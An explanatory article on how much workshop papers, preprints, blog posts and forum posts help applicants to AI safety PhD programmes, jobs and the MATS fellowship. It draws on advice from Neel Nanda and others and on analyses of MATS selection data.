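In the United States, students can apply for a PhD straight from a four-year bachelor's degree. They usually apply to a department, where a committee and individual professors share the decision, though how much say each has varies from place to place. Krishnamurthi thinks emailing professors beforehand generally makes little difference, though it can stop an interesting application from getting lost.

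Gleave explains that applicants to UK programs should contact a possible supervisor first, agree on a topic and write a fairly detailed proposal of two or three pages. A workshop paper may be more useful here than in the American system, because the student can send it with the first email to someone who knows the subject and has a reason to read it, and the proposal can continue the paper's work. For example, one Cambridge professor recruiting one or two students for 2026 told applicants in *prospective students* to name him as supervisor and have their letters in by 2 December 2025.

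UK admissions criteria depend on how the place is funded. According to a commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, places paid for by a supervisor's grant depend almost entirely on that supervisor's opinion. Centres for doctoral training, which admit groups of funded students to programmes on a theme such as safe and trusted AI, have their own criteria and, in the commenter's opinion, give more weight to grades. Another commenter put the centres' acceptance rate at about 10%. Some UK programmes have spring deadlines for students who bring their own funding, so a late-February acceptance from an ICLR workshop could arrive in time.

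Jonas Geiping, whose group in Tübingen, Germany, works on the safety and security of machine learning, writes in *Openings* that new PhD students should have a master's degree, ideally in computer science or mathematics, but don't necessarily need a background in machine learning. He welcomes anything that shows an interest in research or coding, including links to code on GitHub, so a workshop paper would help but isn't expected.

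### Preprints and forum posts

There is much less advice about preprints. Md Abrar Jahin, himself an applicant, believes that even one arXiv paper can make an impact if it has exceptional depth and could clearly appear at a top venue, and that committees are usually perceptive enough to see this. A specialist who opens the paper may see it, but someone who looks at a CV for 20 seconds probably can't. A preprint probably depends even more than a workshop paper on a recommender who can explain why it is good.

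Applicants can use blog posts, though not usually as publications. A McGill professor's *prospective students* page asks for a report, article or paper, which can be a school assignment or a blog post, to gauge the applicant's written English. Krishnamurthi suggests that students without a paper write good summaries of papers they have read, or reimplement an algorithm and test it. He says potential supervisors will often spend as much time on this sort of portfolio as on the traditional parts of an application.

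Blog posts may count for more in AI safety than in most fields. On the 2021 panel, another PhD student said that a blog post on safety might be relevant enough to go on a résumé, and that a sympathetic professor could take an interest in an applicant's LessWrong posts. These were students' impressions, and no professor or department seems to have said publicly how an Alignment Forum post compares with a workshop paper. An applicant can link to a good post in the statement of purpose when applying to a supervisor who reads the forum. Other readers will probably need a sentence explaining what the forum is and what the post found.

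## What hiring managers and mentors say

People who hire and mentor safety researchers mostly say they care much more about how good an applicant's research is than where it appeared. A workshop paper is one way to show them that research, as is a preprint, a blog post or a public code repository. But a paper gives little evidence of engineering skill, which many of these jobs depend on.

The most detailed public advice comes from Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Over four years he has mentored about 50 people, mainly through MATS, and about seven of them now work at leading AI companies.

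### Why managers want finished research

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called a paper "kind of a portable credential". He said it doesn't matter whether someone wrote it during a prestigious PhD or alone, as long as the work is good and people have enough time to realise that. People often don't have the time, so they decide what to read using shortcuts such as the applicant's lab. A workshop acceptance may help an unknown applicant in the same way, by getting someone to open the paper.

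Nanda considers public research the best credential for getting a job, a PhD place or a mentor, and suggests four formats. A blog post is the simplest, and he thinks it's fine to start there. An arXiv preprint looks more like research to outsiders and takes little extra effort if the blog post is already good. A workshop paper has a much lower bar than a conference paper, which takes a fair bit more work and ideally a co-author who knows the academic conventions. He thinks people generally overestimate how good a preprint or workshop paper has to be.

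Nanda says people in interpretability care less about peer review than people in most academic subfields. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he says that in safety, doing work people respect matters more than getting it into conferences. But he concedes that he is in a fortunate position. He thinks first-author papers at top conferences could be a meaningful career boost for many of his readers, "especially your first 1-2 papers".

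If that's right, someone with two workshop papers would probably gain more from getting one into a main track than from writing a third. Nanda tells his mentees to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, and to worry about what reviewers like only near the end. If changes made to please reviewers make the paper worse, they can undo them before posting it on arXiv.

Nanda values finished work because hiring managers have to decide whether to hire people they know little about, while every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore want evidence that is hard to fake, and he thinks a record of completed projects is the best evidence of research skill. If the record is good enough, the interviews may only need to check for red flags and confirm that the person can write code and run experiments.

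AI tools have made workshop papers easier to fake since Nanda gave this advice. By his reasoning, a workshop paper should now count for less unless the applicant can back it up, for example by sharing the code and explaining which experiments failed.

He also has a much higher opinion of work that states its limitations up front, and he thinks competent researchers see through attempts to make results sound exciting. A careful workshop paper with a negative result might therefore impress him more than a conference paper that claims too much.

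### Engineering skill and references

Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. He means the ability to work in a large AI company's codebase, which hundreds of people have written and nobody can keep in their head, rather than the ability to solve short coding interview puzzles. Nanda says this skill is hard to learn outside such a company, though a fantastic researcher can make up for not having it.

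Most student papers require only small-scale code, often in a notebook that nobody else will use. A manager at a large lab could admire such a paper and still doubt that the student could work well in the lab's codebase.

The 80,000 Hours career guide reports two rough tests for engineers, neither of which requires a publication. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineer candidate who shared the team's interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, in a few weeks.

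These tests are several years old, and coding agents can now do much of the work. A reproduced paper on GitHub is weaker evidence than it used to be, for much the same reason as a workshop paper. Nanda expects the skills of experienced engineers to be much harder to automate, so contributions to a large shared project that other engineers have reviewed are probably better evidence.

Nanda thinks referees exaggerate so much, especially in the United States, that hiring managers can mostly ignore references unless they know the referee or understand the referee's conventions. PhD admissions have a similar problem with recommendation letters. He recommends programmes like MATS partly because the mentor may already know the people who are hiring.

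A workshop paper can help an applicant meet researchers. Nanda advises emailing a paper's first author or someone who recently joined a team, because team leaders get too much email. He is more interested in how someone helped with a particular paper than in which lab they belong to. An applicant with a workshop paper can describe their contribution in two sentences and link to the paper.

A research lead at Timaeus, a small safety research organisation, gives similar advice in *So you want to work on technical AI safety*. He suggests choosing a small open problem that an organisation cares about, working on it, and asking the organisation's researchers for feedback. He thinks this alone would put someone well above the average job candidate. After joining Timaeus, he learned that a post on his personal website had been "fairly influential" in the decision to hire him.

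But he already had a PhD in combinatorics and a couple of years' experience as a software engineer, so someone without that background shouldn't expect a blog post to help as much. He also warns that many employers screen applicants with coding puzzles and would rather reject a good candidate than hire a bad one. A paper is unlikely to help someone who fails that screen. He recommends practising until you can reliably solve a medium-difficulty puzzle in under half an hour.

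### Whether a safety job needs a PhD

Some technical safety jobs require a PhD, but many don't. The 80,000 Hours guide distinguishes between research leads, who propose projects and set their direction, and contributors, who carry them out. The vast majority of leads have a PhD. Contributors often don't need one, particularly if the job is mostly engineering, and some become leads later without going back to university. At some large labs, the two roles are already not clearly separated.

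Many researchers who do theoretical work have a PhD in mathematics or computer science. But in 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theory, said it was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked instead for things like ideas about open problems in alignment and experience proving theorems or designing algorithms.

Nanda has only an undergraduate degree and thinks a PhD would have held back his career. He told 80,000 Hours that PhDs often don't matter much if someone has a good research record. He does see advantages in a PhD, such as the freedom to spend years on a subject no company would fund. His main objections are the four to six years it takes and the risk of a bad supervisor.

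Nanda is also an unusual case, as he says himself. He attributes his success mostly to luck, including joining interpretability when it was tiny, which let him quickly become one of its most experienced people. The field is far more crowded now, so an applicant without a PhD probably needs a stronger record than Nanda did at the same stage.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS is the best-documented example of how safety researchers choose people. MATS says on its website that it admits about 4–7% of applicants. Mentors look for evidence that someone can learn quickly and do strong research, and MATS says this evidence can include publications, blog posts and open-source projects. It doesn't rank these or mention any publication venue. Depending on the mentor, applicants may also have to take a coding test or submit a sample of research.

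*Are the composite weights right?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, gives more detail about the summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against a set of criteria. The top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the candidates they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers.

A language model scored each application before any mentor saw it. Applicants to a programme that does this should explain what their paper found and what they did themselves, because a mentor may never see an application that gets a low score.

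For experimental research, research skills made up half the score, and technical and soft skills made up the rest. The analysis also found the weights that would have best predicted whether at least one mentor team ranked an applicant.

| Attribute | Weight MATS used | Weight that best fitted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
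| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

Research skills best predicted whether mentors ranked an applicant, but the exact weights made little difference. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, MATS's score put the ranked one higher 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The fitted weights raised this to 71%, and weighting all five attributes equally did about as well as MATS's own formula. The sample had 480 applicants and mentors ranked only 65, so the small improvement could be due to chance.

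Mentors may still consider machine-learning engineering despite its zero. Most people in the sample had reached this stage because of their total score, so those who were weak in one area tended to be strong in another, which can make a useful skill look worthless.

MATS also adjusts the research score for relevance. The score counts in full if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects they applied for, but MATS multiplies it by 0.85 for adjacent work and 0.6 for distant work. On a ten-point scale, a 9 for distant research would become 5.4, below a 6 for directly relevant research. A workshop paper on the mentor's own subject could therefore count for more than a main-track paper on something unrelated. The analysis has no separate figures for workshop and main-track papers, so it can't show how often this happens.

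Two earlier cohorts, 8.0 and 9.0, had a separate score for publication record. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another analysis in the same series, found that this score contributed more than anything else in the application to predicting who would publish after the programme. This isn't surprising, because people who have published before probably know how to do it again. The numbers are also small, since only 13 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 had published by then.

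It's harder to predict who will do well during the fellowship. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. All the application features together, including publication record, accounted for 34% of the variation in ratings in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0. Both figures are probably too high, because the model was tested on the same few dozen fellows used to fit it. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts studied.

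These results cover only people MATS admitted, who probably already had fairly good records. Publication records are a poor guide to which of them will be good at research, but might be a better guide across the whole applicant pool.

### Where MATS fellows go next

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers. About 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. But MATS turns away at least nine in ten applicants, so many of the people it picks might have found such jobs anyway.

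According to the unsigned analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a reference from their mentor. These answers give some idea of what alumni think helped, but those who respond are probably more successful than average, and they may not know why an employer chose them.

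The survey also suggests that many fellows find work before they publish. Of the 33 respondents from the two most recent cohorts, 32 said they worked at an AI safety organisation, but only 12 reported a publication since joining MATS. Some may have counted the fellowship as their job. Even so, a mentor's reference or an unfinished project may have been enough to get several of them hired.

A separate tracker lists 295 MATS fellows from cohorts 5.0 to 8.1, of whom 203 (69%) had at least one paper after the programme. A fellowship may therefore be a good way for someone with only a workshop paper to get a stronger paper and a referee whom employers know. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so an unsuccessful applicant can try again within months, while most PhD programmes admit students once a year.

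All these outcome figures are provisional. MATS says in a job advert for an Impact Analyst that it needs someone to build "a reliable pipeline of data on fellow career and research outcomes".

### Is a forum post enough?

Researchers who write for the Alignment Forum and LessWrong disagree about whether they should also publish elsewhere. Some argue that the minority of posts that make a real research contribution should also go on arXiv, where academic search tools will index them and other researchers will be more comfortable citing them.

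Being easy to find especially helps someone with no reputation, because nobody is looking out for their next post. But citations can take a year or more to build up, which is too late for most applications. A preprint helps sooner because an academic or hiring manager will recognise it as research without knowing what the Alignment Forum is.

Turning a post into a preprint can also take a lot of work. One researcher spent less than 20 hours writing up a post and another 89 hours turning it into a paper. Nanda's view that a preprint takes little extra effort probably holds only for posts that already read like papers. Even he had trouble with his write-up of one of his best-known results, on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. arXiv rejected it as a converted blog post, then rejected a version he had properly typeset.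 First-time authors now also need an endorsement to submit to arXiv.

Others go further and say safety researchers should write for academic venues and go through peer review. They argue that many machine-learning academics are interested in safety and have useful expertise, but won't read informal posts full of unfamiliar jargon. Reviewers can also point out when somebody has already done the work. One proponent adds, a little cynically, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition, because anyone who wants to work on the same problem has to talk to them.

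That last point hardly applies to students, since few people are trying to compete with them. The rest of the argument is stronger for students than for established researchers, because students are more likely to have missed earlier work and may need to impress academics who have never heard of them or the forum.

A full-time alignment researcher replied that peer review clearly wasn't worth his time. He was already reaching the neuroscientists he wanted to talk to. He thought writing for machine-learning conferences could halve the useful work some people get done, or reduce it further if it changed which problems they chose. Another researcher answered that the first was unusually proactive about contacting people and already had a PhD. Early-career researchers without a PhD may struggle to be taken seriously unless they have a record that outsiders recognise.

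His argument holds only if he has something better to do with the time. That may be true of an experienced researcher with a clear agenda, but students can rarely be confident that their next idea is worth more than a proper write-up of the last one. The argument also applies more to repeated conference submissions, which can take up a year, than to a four-page workshop paper. A student can usually submit that paper to a non-archival workshop and post a readable version on the forum.

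Nanda and the researcher at Timaeus describe what they value, but nobody seems to have compared such statements with whom these teams hire. Both also work on interpretability, where peer review may matter less than elsewhere. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, MATS mentors in interpretability put a lot of weight on mathematics and relevant research, while mentors working on oversight and control, which aims to stop AI systems causing harm even if they are unsafe, favoured software engineering and soft skills. A workshop paper would therefore probably help more when applying to an interpretability mentor.
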